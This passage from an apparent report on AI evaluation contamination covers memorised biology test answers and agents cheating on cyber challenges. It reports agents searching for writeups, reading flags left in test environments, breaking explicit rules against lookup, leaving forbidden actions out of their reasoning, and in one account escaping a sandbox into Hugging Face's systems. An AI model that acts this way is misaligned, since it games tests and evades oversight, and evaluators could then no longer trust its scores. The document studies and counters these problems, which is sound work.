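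Li and colleagues regarded a low score on WMDP as more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine its knowledge into a working plan. A leaked key can only raise a score, so a low score is still reassuring even if the model may have seen the key.

Developers can also train on public questions deliberately. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, among other material, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They used different tests to measure the result. An evaluator testing someone else's model may not know whether its training included those questions.

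### Published protocols with a planted error

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks from FutureHouse, which published most of the collection and withheld the rest. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the question writers took published protocols and altered or removed individual steps. Each question describes what goes wrong when someone follows the flawed protocol, and the model must identify the step to correct or add.

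Suppose a published protocol uses PCR to copy a stretch of DNA 2,000 letters long. The machine heats the sample to 95 °C to separate the two strands, cools it to 55 °C so the primers can attach, and holds it at 72 °C for two minutes while an enzyme copies the stretch. It repeats this cycle 30 times. A question writer changes the two minutes to 15 seconds. The writer then describes a student who found no 2,000-letter product at the end, although a 200-letter test piece in the same run copied well, and asks what the student should change.

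A model that has memorized the published protocol can find the error by comparison. The original has two minutes where the question has 15 seconds, so the model proposes restoring the original time. It doesn't have to know what the enzyme does or why it copied the short piece but not the long one.

A model that understands PCR can work out the answer without having seen the protocol. The enzyme copies roughly 1,000 letters of DNA a minute, so it copies about 250 in 15 seconds. That is enough for the test piece, but the 2,000-letter stretch needs about two minutes. A model that has seen the protocol gives the same correct answer, so the score can't show whether a model recalled the answer or worked it out.

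If the student wanted to copy 4,000 letters instead, the remembered protocol would still give two minutes, while the calculation would give four. The question writer could also make harmless changes, such as halving the volume of the whole mixture and running 32 cycles instead of 30. A model that compares the texts would then find three differences and have to identify which one matters.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) raise a more basic objection to ProtocolQA, one that holds even if no model has memorised anything. Someone who wanted to misuse a published protocol could read the correct version, so it is unclear what a model adds by repairing a damaged copy. They also doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory.

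Ivanov's BioLP-bench also requires a model to find a mistake in an altered protocol. Amazon's evaluation describes it as 800 samples based on 11 real protocols, an average of 73 per protocol. A model that had memorized those 11 protocols would have the correct version of every altered protocol in the test. Models can also learn from a lot of similar material. *BioProBench*, a public collection for training and testing, contains 27,000 protocols and more than 550,000 questions.

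Ivanov noticed that two models with similar scores on ProtocolQA had very different scores on BioLP-bench, and said that nobody knew why. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. GPT-4o may have remembered more of the 11 protocols. The test format may also explain the difference, because only ProtocolQA was multiple-choice. Lucky guesses raise every model's score on a multiple-choice test, but they help the weakest models most, which narrows the gap between models.

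### What an open-ended format changes

OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA as short-answer questions. In the PCR example, the original options might have been a longer copying step, a higher temperature for attaching the primers, more primer, and fewer cycles. A model could rule out two of these and guess between the other two. Without the options, it has to name the remedy, and a grader compares its answer with a reference answer. In the version that Wallace and colleagues used, the grader was GPT-4o.

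The change makes lucky guesses rare, removes any clues in the wording of the options, and makes a memorised answer letter useless. A model that compares the question with the original protocol can still answer as easily as before, because "hold it at 72 °C for two minutes" is a complete short answer. Wallace and colleagues blocked protocols.io during this test because a model with a browser could have looked up the originals there.

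The short-answer version is harder. Ho and Berg counted LAB-Bench as largely saturated by June 2025, with the best models near the top of the scale. On the short-answer questions, every model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which OpenAI took from a trial with 19 scientists. The protocols and the multiple-choice questions had been public for years by then, so exposure alone was not enough for these models to match the experts.

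The gpt-oss experiment gives a similar result. Wallace and colleagues had another model, o3, plant errors in protocols from the internet and then trained gpt-oss to find them. This was direct practice for ProtocolQA, on the same kind of source text, but the trained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well a leading model of late 2026 would do after the same training.

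### Private questions with published answers

SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine methods, such as western blotting, which detects a particular protein in a sample, and ways to get bacteria to take up DNA. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions. SecureBio controls who can use them, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer key. But standard laboratory manuals describe the methods, so a model may well have been trained on a paragraph that answers a question.

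As with the textbook PCR remedy, the model can then give users the correct answer, but its score may overstate how well it would handle a failure that no manual describes. Keeping the questions secret can't prevent this, because the relevant text was public before anyone wrote them.

Models do very well on this material. In SecureBio's April 2026 testing, an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Reflection later found that 13 open models scored between 43.2% and 59.3%. According to SecureBio, a score of 33% beats the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions in their own fields. The breadth of the models' training text could explain much of their lead.

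### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure help with practical problems that researchers usually take to a colleague. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the test came about. SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a conference, and required at least a year of graduate-level research. The average was nearly six years. In the end, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives a figure of 57 virologists.)

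Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People without virology expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. It kept 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general molecular biology methods, as well as some virology it considered too hazardous.

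The usual format is stricter than ordinary multiple choice. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten.

For comparison, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from the areas they knew best. The experts had internet access, as Ho and Berg note, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025, and it outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert. Google had released it in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

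Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test. It outscored every expert, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Later in 2026, Reflection tested open models on the text-only questions. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, which includes the questions with images. Newer closed models have probably scored higher still.

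### What the experts' low score shows

The experts scored only 22.1% on questions in their own fields with the web available, which is good evidence that the answers are hard to look up. SecureBio had already removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching. If a single clear web page answered a typical VCT question, the experts should have found it more often.

The score is much weaker evidence about what a model remembers. An expert who searches has to guess which words the right page uses, and will eventually stop looking. A model has processed a large part of the public web in training, without anyone having to know which pages would matter later. The answer to a question might be spread over a forum post, a remark in a methods section and a line in a patent. No search would bring up all three together, but a model could have learned from each.

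SecureBio attributes the models' lead to their training text, which it believes contains the field's shared opinion in scattered pieces, including know-how that individual experts regard as tacit. This is an interpretation, since SecureBio did not trace answers back to particular texts. If it is right, many VCT questions depend on knowledge that somebody wrote down, but not where a person would find it.

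The low score also has causes unrelated to the web. Under the strict scoring, an expert who finds three of four correct statements gets no credit. The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio was surprised by how often other individual experts did not reach it. SecureBio also saw AI models consistently disagree with the key on some questions. The key may be wrong on some of these, and a model would then lose points for a correct answer.

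### Why a later report counts 279 questions

Reflection describes the VCT as a set of 279 questions, not 322, because it used VCT-V2, a second version that SecureBio released on 24 July 2026. VCT-V2 has 172 questions with images, 49 fewer than the first version, and 107 text-only questions, six more than the first. SecureBio must therefore have added at least six text-only questions, either by writing new ones or by rewriting questions that had images.

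Reflection doesn't explain the change. SecureBio may have removed questions with disputed answer keys, or it may have had other reasons, such as suspected leaks. A score on the 279 questions isn't strictly comparable with one on the original 322, even if both are called VCT scores.

### Who can see the questions

SecureBio doesn't offer the VCT as an open download. In a project FAQ for a test of this kind, it wrote that the test would not be open access, but that it might publish part of the test or grant conditional access. Some developers have the questions. Reflection ran the 107 text-only questions three times on each of 13 models and scored the answers itself, so it presumably also had the answer key. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for the 101 text-only questions in the first version, and xAI lists the VCT among its tests.

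SecureBio forbids companies from training on any part of its tests. It puts canary strings in the files and checks whether tasks have leaked publicly. When it runs a private test for a developer, it reports only summary figures and doesn't share the solutions. It also keeps some tasks that no outside organisation sees.

The VCT questions are withheld from the public, but several companies have copies. The questions stay secret only if those companies keep their copies safe and out of their training data. A company could let a question into its training data by accident, without breaking any rule, for example if an employee copies it into a document that the company later uses for training.

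### OpenAI's unpublished questions

OpenAI has two question sets meant to test tacit knowledge. It created the first, a multiple-choice test, with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of its questions are so obscure that an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others are about problems that only someone who had tried the procedure would recognise. OpenAI says it has never published the set and calls it uncontaminated. The experts' most common answer was right 80% of the time, so much of this knowledge is shared within the field. The correct answer is also always among the options, which gives a model some information.

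TroubleshootingBench, the second set, avoids this with short written answers. OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves that were not online. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to significantly change several steps. For each protocol, the scientist wrote three questions about a step carried out badly, such as grinding a tissue sample the wrong way, and described the result. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52. Twelve other experts then answered one question per protocol. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold.

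Remembering a published protocol is much less useful here than in ProtocolQA. Suppose a student uses a tube of primers before it has fully thawed. Because the liquid is unevenly concentrated, the student adds too little primer and the PCR fails. The protocol contains no error, so comparing it with a published original wouldn't reveal the cause. If the scientist had adapted the original, the comparison would show several deliberate changes, none of which caused the failure. But many manuals include the advice to thaw and mix tubes completely, so a model could still have learned the solution from published text even if the protocol itself is unpublished.

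OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday use, includes both sets, along with the short-answer ProtocolQA and 350 virology questions from SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues describe the VCT as an updated version of those virology questions, which explains why OpenAI gives the same expert score of 22.1%.

| Test | OpenAI's description of its exposure | Expert baseline | Result for GPT-5.5 Instant |
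|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | "Fully held-out" | 22.1% | Above the baseline |
| ProtocolQA, short answers (108 questions) | Errors planted in common published protocols | 54% | Below the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | "Uncontaminated", never published | 80% | Just above if refusals count as correct, below if they are left out |
| TroubleshootingBench (52 protocols) | Procedures not available online | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

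GPT-5.5 Instant compared best with the experts on the virology questions, which are private. If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, it should have compared best on ProtocolQA, where the source protocols are public. The comparison is rough because the virology test is multiple choice and the ProtocolQA test is not. OpenAI also uses different baselines, the median expert for virology and the 80th percentile for TroubleshootingBench.

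Terms such as "held-out" and "uncontaminated" refer to the questions and protocols. OpenAI can check that it did not train on a file it created. It is much harder to check that no forum post or thesis contains the same know-how, and the VCT results suggest that such texts are more common than experts assume.

### Evidence that models have memorised biology questions

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that training contamination can make a model look more capable when test questions resemble its training data. There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is in biology, much less than for hacking. The biology sets appear to have no published equivalent of the Palisade probe, in which an agent submitted flags without solving the tasks, or of CyberGym's comparison of vulnerabilities from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff.

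Such experiments are harder to do in biology. A correct multiple-choice letter or short phrase is much weaker evidence that a model memorized the answer than a recited flag is. Software vulnerabilities also become public one at a time, on known dates, so an evaluator can sort them by age. A biology question set usually appears all at once, and the facts behind it may have been in print for decades. A similar comparison would require a second set of equally difficult questions that the model could not have seen.

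OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training text by about half. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount and was about as good on general tests, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. This is indirect evidence that the scores didn't depend mainly on remembering particular passages, since otherwise gpt-oss should have done somewhat worse. But the models differed in other ways too, and well-known protocols exist in so many copies that half of them may be enough to learn from.

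SecureBio can measure leakage better because it regularly compares models' results on its shared and private tasks. A model that did much better on the shared tasks would probably have seen some of them. SecureBio's statement of its practices describes this check but gives no results.

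## Finding the solution online during the test

A model that never saw a writeup in training can still read one during the test if it has web access or if somebody left the answer on its machine. Since late 2025, evaluators have searched thousands of traces for this. One audit found it in 0.3% of attempts, and another found signs of it in more than a third of passes.

### How a solution gets into a running test

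Many evaluators give an agent a search tool. The model writes a query, and the test software sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's prompt as text. With another tool, the model can open any page in the results, including a writeup.

An agent without a search tool can still find a published solution if its machine is online, because the commands that download software also download web pages and code repositories. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages taking apart a program from a 2023 competition, remarked that the challenge was known, and searched for it. It then downloaded the organisers' collection of writeups and read a solution script that contained the flag.

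The answer can also be on the machine before the test starts, like the flag that CAISI accidentally left in a configuration file. Exposed answers may be more common than lookups. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 240 old challenges and traced the origin of 1,056 flags. In 151 cases (14%), the model found the flag in the challenge environment without having shown an attack that would reveal it. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. Human reviewers attributed nine of those to memory, which leaves eight lookups. The 151 probably include some legitimate solutions, because the intended attack on a very easy challenge can look like a shortcut.

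Searching for a general technique is legitimate. Someone attacking a real system can read about how repeating-key ciphers fail, but won't find a page explaining how to break into that particular system. CAISI defines solution contamination as an agent solving the task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. This definition allows a search for "known-plaintext attack on repeating XOR" but not one for "Grandmother's Cookbook writeup". If the general search happens to list such a writeup, Kouremetis and colleagues still count the model as clean as long as it doesn't open the page.

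### Four passes in CAISI's old logs

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched the logs of tests it had run earlier for other purposes. CAISI gave three language models the log of each attempt, a list of known shortcuts, the official solution, and the pass or fail result. Each model rated its confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent had taken a shortcut. CAISI kept the attempts with an average rating of at least 5, and staff checked by hand the ones that had passed the test.

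On Cybench, CAISI found four passes that depended on a published flag or walkthrough, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched the text for the characters that begin that competition's flags, and submitted the match. CAISI found no such passes by the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI had not told the agents that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs, so they had not broken a written rule.

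Hamin and Edelman report that 0.3% of Cybench logs contain a pass of this kind, and call the figure a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed some. If it counts only these four cases, CAISI had between about 1,100 and 1,600 logs. Many of the logs came from models that were worse at using tools than GPT-5. GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 challenges at least once, so its three cases make up at most 7.5% of its attempts.

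CAISI also found that shortcuts failed much more often than they succeeded. Every model it checked for guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. An audit that counts all attempts will therefore report a much higher rate of shortcuts than one that counts only those that led to a pass.

### Dreadnode's experiment

In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported testing 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. Each agent had a command line, a search tool and tools for opening web pages, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The researchers ran every model once on every challenge under each of three prompts.

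The baseline prompt contained no rule about looking up answers. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, not to read the flag from configuration files or other parts of the test system, and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. The severe prompt added that the evaluators were monitoring the run. It listed the forbidden actions and said that any of them would result in automatic failure, even if the flag was correct.

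The researchers audited the traces in four stages. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each trace and judged whether the agent had cheated. A program then searched the trace for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a search query. The researchers added this stage because the judge tended to miss things in traces of more than 100 messages, and the average trace had about 111. Next, the judge looked again at the places where it and the program disagreed. Finally, a human reviewer settled the remaining cases and spot-checked others. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the whole procedure on a separate set of traces.

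Their strict definition of cheating includes searching for the challenge's writeup, even if the search returns nothing, and searching the agent's own machine for the flag. They call a pass with any sign of cheating a "cheated pass", listed as a "tainted pass" in the table below.

| Prompt | Attempts | Attempts with cheating | Passes | Clean passes | Tainted passes, as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
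| Baseline | 506 | 33.0% | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 78 (37.1%) |
| Standard | 483 | 18.6% | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 30 (14.7%) |
| Severe | 506 | 8.5% | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 11 (5.9%) |

In the baseline, 22 models each attempted 23 challenges, for a total of 506 attempts. The models submitted the correct flag in 210 attempts, a pass rate of 41.5%. The auditors found no sign of cheating in 132 of these passes, so the clean solve rate was 26.1% of all attempts. The other 78 passes, or 37.1% of all passes, were tainted. The standard prompt has fewer attempts because the researchers excluded Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without doing anything.

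Of the 167 baseline attempts with cheating, 161 included a web search or a page visit. Even with the cheating, 89 of the 167 failed or ran out of time. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model that never looked for a solution, passed none of the challenges.

### What a tainted pass says about ability

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, and describe GPT-5.4's baseline score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes were clean. This probably exaggerates the inflation, because a model that looked for a solution may have been able to pass without one.

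Over all the models, the clean solve rate rose by about ten percentage points under the standard prompt, which suggests that many models had searched for solutions they didn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. Of its 19 baseline passes, 11 were tainted. Under the standard prompt, it passed 20 of the 23 challenges without any sign of cheating, so it must have cleanly solved at least eight of those 11. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine. Both increases are larger than the four or so challenges that the researchers estimate a model's result can vary by chance between runs.

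On other challenges, nearly the whole score came from lookup. Three cryptography challenges had 20 baseline passes in total, all tainted. Across all three prompts, the models attempted these challenges 195 times, and only one attempt was a clean solve. On a web challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for more than 200 messages, then searched for the challenge by name, found the missing step in a writeup, adapted it and passed.

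True ability in the baseline runs therefore lies between the clean solve rate and the pass rate for those runs. For most models, the clean solve rate under the standard prompt is a better estimate than either. It can still be too high, because passes that rely on memory count as clean.

### Why one audit found 0.3% and another 37.1%

CAISI's figure is the share of all attempts, including failures, that were tainted passes, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes only. Dreadnode's 78 tainted passes were 15.4% of all its attempts. That is still about 50 times CAISI's figure, so the different denominators explain only part of the difference.

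Different definitions also explain part of the gap between CAISI's and Dreadnode's results. CAISI counted a pass only if the shortcut led to it, whereas Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had searched for the solution. Dreadnode's models were also up to a year newer and generally better at using tools. In CAISI's logs, the two models that looked up solutions were among the most capable.

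The agents' tools probably had the largest effect on how often they looked up solutions. CAISI found its agents downloading walkthroughs with general programming tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. Milner and colleagues used an agent design without a search tool, and tested five of the models that Dreadnode also tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found eight lookups, less than 1% of the flags. They counted only flags that came from an outside source, not methods copied from a writeup, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference. When Lee and colleagues added web search to the same agent design, its score on a different set of old challenges nearly doubled, partly because it copied flags.

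The prompts don't explain the contrast with CAISI, since neither forbade looking up solutions. But they would matter in a comparison with a stricter evaluator, because tainted passes fell to 11 of 506 attempts (2.2%) under Dreadnode's severe prompt.

For the same reasons, nobody can apply Dreadnode's rates to a developer's own results. Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. In Dreadnode's baseline, five of the same model's 20 passes were tainted. That does not justify reducing Anthropic's figure by a quarter, because a developer may run the test offline, where web lookups are impossible, or may use other tools and allow more attempts.

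Readers can't assume that the developer's figure is free of cheating, either. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the reports of the four developers in their study that test cyber skills (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found no mention of an audit for cheating on those tests. The developers' traces would show whether any occurred. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that benchmark builders can't guarantee that nobody will look up the answers, because lookup depends on the model, tools and run. They want evaluators to record with each score whether lookup occurred.

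### The UK institute's rates

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as any action that serves as a shortcut to the goal and is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. This includes searching for a solution online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The cheating rates it reports therefore cover more than online searches, and they include attempts whether or not the model got anything from them.

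An automated monitor labelled the traces. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists results for five models, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each. Three of the models were also in Dreadnode's study.

| Model | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe | AISI |
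|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not tested | not tested | not tested | 7.8% |

AISI's tasks came with rules, and its rates are closer to Dreadnode's rates with a rule in the prompt than to the baseline rates. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 ranges from 4.3% to 43.5% depending on the instructions, so a cheating rate means little without the test conditions. With 475 runs, chance can move a rate of this size by up to about three percentage points either way, so the three GPT models may not differ at all, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

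AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. Staff also read the traces before AISI publishes a capability result, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised a published score.

### Lookup in medical and biology questions

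There is no comparable audit of weapons-related biology tests, but one study covers medicine and neighbouring subjects. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web over many steps before they answer. One agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Such questions circulate widely on exam-preparation sites.

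A model can find many of a test's answers online without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it needed few of those answers.

Leaks can raise scores more on harder questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. But Tongyi Deep Research found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add two percentage points at most. The estimate must therefore include weaker leaks, such as pages that repeat the question without the answer, and the study found that those didn't reliably help.

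Legitimate sources are also harder to distinguish from leaked answers in biology. Valyu, an agent that appears to rely on selected sources such as the research database PubMed, found none of the answers to the licensing questions but 78% of the answers on a test whose questions came from PubMed abstracts. A scientist would read the same abstracts, and the score would mislead only an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model can reason its way to the result, rather than whether it can find facts in the literature.

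### What each remedy prevents

The most direct remedy is to cut the network connection so that agents can't search for or download writeups, but this also blocks legitimate internet use. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install software, and on cyber tests also to consult references. It has taken its coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. Evaluators also have to find and delete any answers left in the test environment. Isolation can also fail. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that in July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber test got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

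Blocking particular sites has fewer drawbacks but leaves more ways to find the answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam and two other question sets. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated those questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

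However, the agents got much of their help from elsewhere. On two of the three sets, scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages older than the test, which suggests that newer pages on other sites contained answers. A list of approved sites avoids this weakness, because the evaluator doesn't have to know where every copy is. It fails if the approved sites contain the answers, as PubMed did for Valyu.

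A rule against cheating is easy to add to the prompt, and in Dreadnode's study it cut attempted cheating from 33.0% to 18.6% or 8.5%, depending on the wording. Eight models still had tainted passes under the severe prompt. One of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, found a writeup, wrote that it should not read it, and opened it some 80 messages later after its own attempts had failed. Seven models that had looked for answers only on the web in the baseline runs began searching the test system instead. A harsh warning may also discourage some models from legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes under the standard prompt and 14 under the severe one. Angulo and colleagues don't accept prompts as a guarantee, because the result would then depend on whether the tested model obeys.

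Reading the traces shows whether the agents followed the rule, but quicker checks don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried a simple program that looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of those with no support, so it hardly distinguished the two. Asking the model is also unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often doesn't mention it. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the forbidden action in 87% of cases. Reviewers have to follow the sequence of commands and results, which takes a long time by hand. AISI and the firm Meridian Labs have built an open-source tool to help with this, Inspect Scout. CAISI, the American centre, gave input on its features, according to its *Analyzing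 Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

An evaluator who finds that a model looked up a solution has to decide how to count the pass. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. That is fair for comparing models, but it can be misleading for judging how dangerous a model is, because the model may also be able to solve the challenge without help. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the solutions to at least eight challenges in one attempt and later solved the same challenges without looking them up. Repeating such attempts offline would be more informative.

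Even perfect isolation and a full audit do not change what a model was trained on. In one of Milner and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed a program that it could not download because its machine failed to find the server. It searched the local files and found nothing useful, then called the challenge "well-known" and wrote the correct flag.

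## Tests that separate recall from problem solving

A model with no network connection and no lookups in its traces may still have passed a test from memory. Some methods for detecting this examine the training data and others examine the model's scores or behaviour, but each misses some kinds of recall.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training text for wording that also appears in a test. The search usually compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes how the developers indexed the 8-grams in 208 benchmarks and looked for matches in every training document. To avoid false alarms from stock phrases, they gave rare n-grams more weight and required closer matches for short test items.

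The developers found few matches. The highest rate, 0.026% of documents, was in a set of reasoning examples for fine-tuning. But a few documents can leak many items, since one answer file can contain a whole benchmark. The developers removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so an evaluator who uses one of the other 190 can't assume that its items are missing from the training data.

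This kind of search finds copies of a question more easily than solutions to it. It will match a writeup of Grandmother's Cookbook that quotes the challenge's description, but one that paraphrases the description and goes straight to the script may not share a single 8-gram with the test item. The developer would also have to search for the flag, the challenge's name and any known solution scripts. The search can also miss translations, as *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns. That project translated a large body of training text into dozens of languages and released it without removing test items.

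*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text-matching misses. The researchers searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts with the same content as a test item in different words. They used a program to find texts with similar meaning and a language model to judge whether each one matched. They then applied developers' published filters to the confirmed matches.

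For problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, the filter OpenAI used for GPT-4, which looks for 50 shared characters, caught 6.5% of the matches. GPT-3's 13-gram filter caught 6.1%, and Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 caught 0.8%. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the Codeforces matches and 0.6% of the matches for MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

Many of these matches would not count as leaks in a hacking test. Spiesberger and colleagues count as a match any text that explains the algorithm needed to solve a problem, such as code that flattens a nested list, and much of that is general technique. But they also found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The Olmo team had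 searched its data for test items but missed these, and has since fixed the error.

Outside evaluators seldom have the training data, so they have to use substitutes such as web search results. For *AICrypto*, a set of cryptography tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the web for each of their 135 multiple-choice questions and compared it with the top ten results. Most questions had no 5-gram in common with their closest match, and only 12 shared more than 30%. But the researchers had reworded every question beforehand, so the search could have missed originals that a model had seen.

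An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also measure whether the model predicts an item's text unusually well, as a sign that the text was in its training data. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), such methods do little better than guessing when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. A related method, which uses the model's internal activity, scored 54.0 for texts that occurred once in training and 51.9 for texts that occurred twice, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Many CTF writeups probably occur only once or twice in training data, since CTFtime has an average of 1.3 usable writeups per challenge.

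### Looking for canary strings

A canary string makes the search easier because it should appear only in the test's files and copies of them. A developer can search the training data for it, and an outsider can check whether the model produces it.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between people, gives an exact procedure for the second check. A program first searches the model's trace for the 28-character canary, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the trace and counts the characters it would have to change, add or delete to turn each stretch into the canary. This second step detects a model that reproduces the canary with a small mistake.

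A positive canary test is strong evidence that the model trained on a file containing the canary string, but not that it remembers any particular answer. The test also may not show which file leaked. AgentFairBench uses the same string in its public repository and its unpublished questions. Its maintainers would infer that the unpublished questions had leaked only if the model's developer had never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish because the repository is public. Using a different string in each would show which one the model had trained on.

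The absence of a hit is much weaker evidence, because a player's writeup may not include the canary. If a developer deletes every document that contains the canary, the model will pass a canary check even if it was trained on blog posts that give every solution. Many tests have no canary at all. *Excess Separability* names four widely used ones, including MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

### Asking for the flag without the files

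Another test gives the model a challenge's description but none of the files or tools needed to solve it. If the model still produces the flag, it is probably recalling it. Palisade's early probe was a looser version of this test because the agent could still use its tools.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter version on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from the NYU collection. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). No model gave an exact flag for any NYU challenge.

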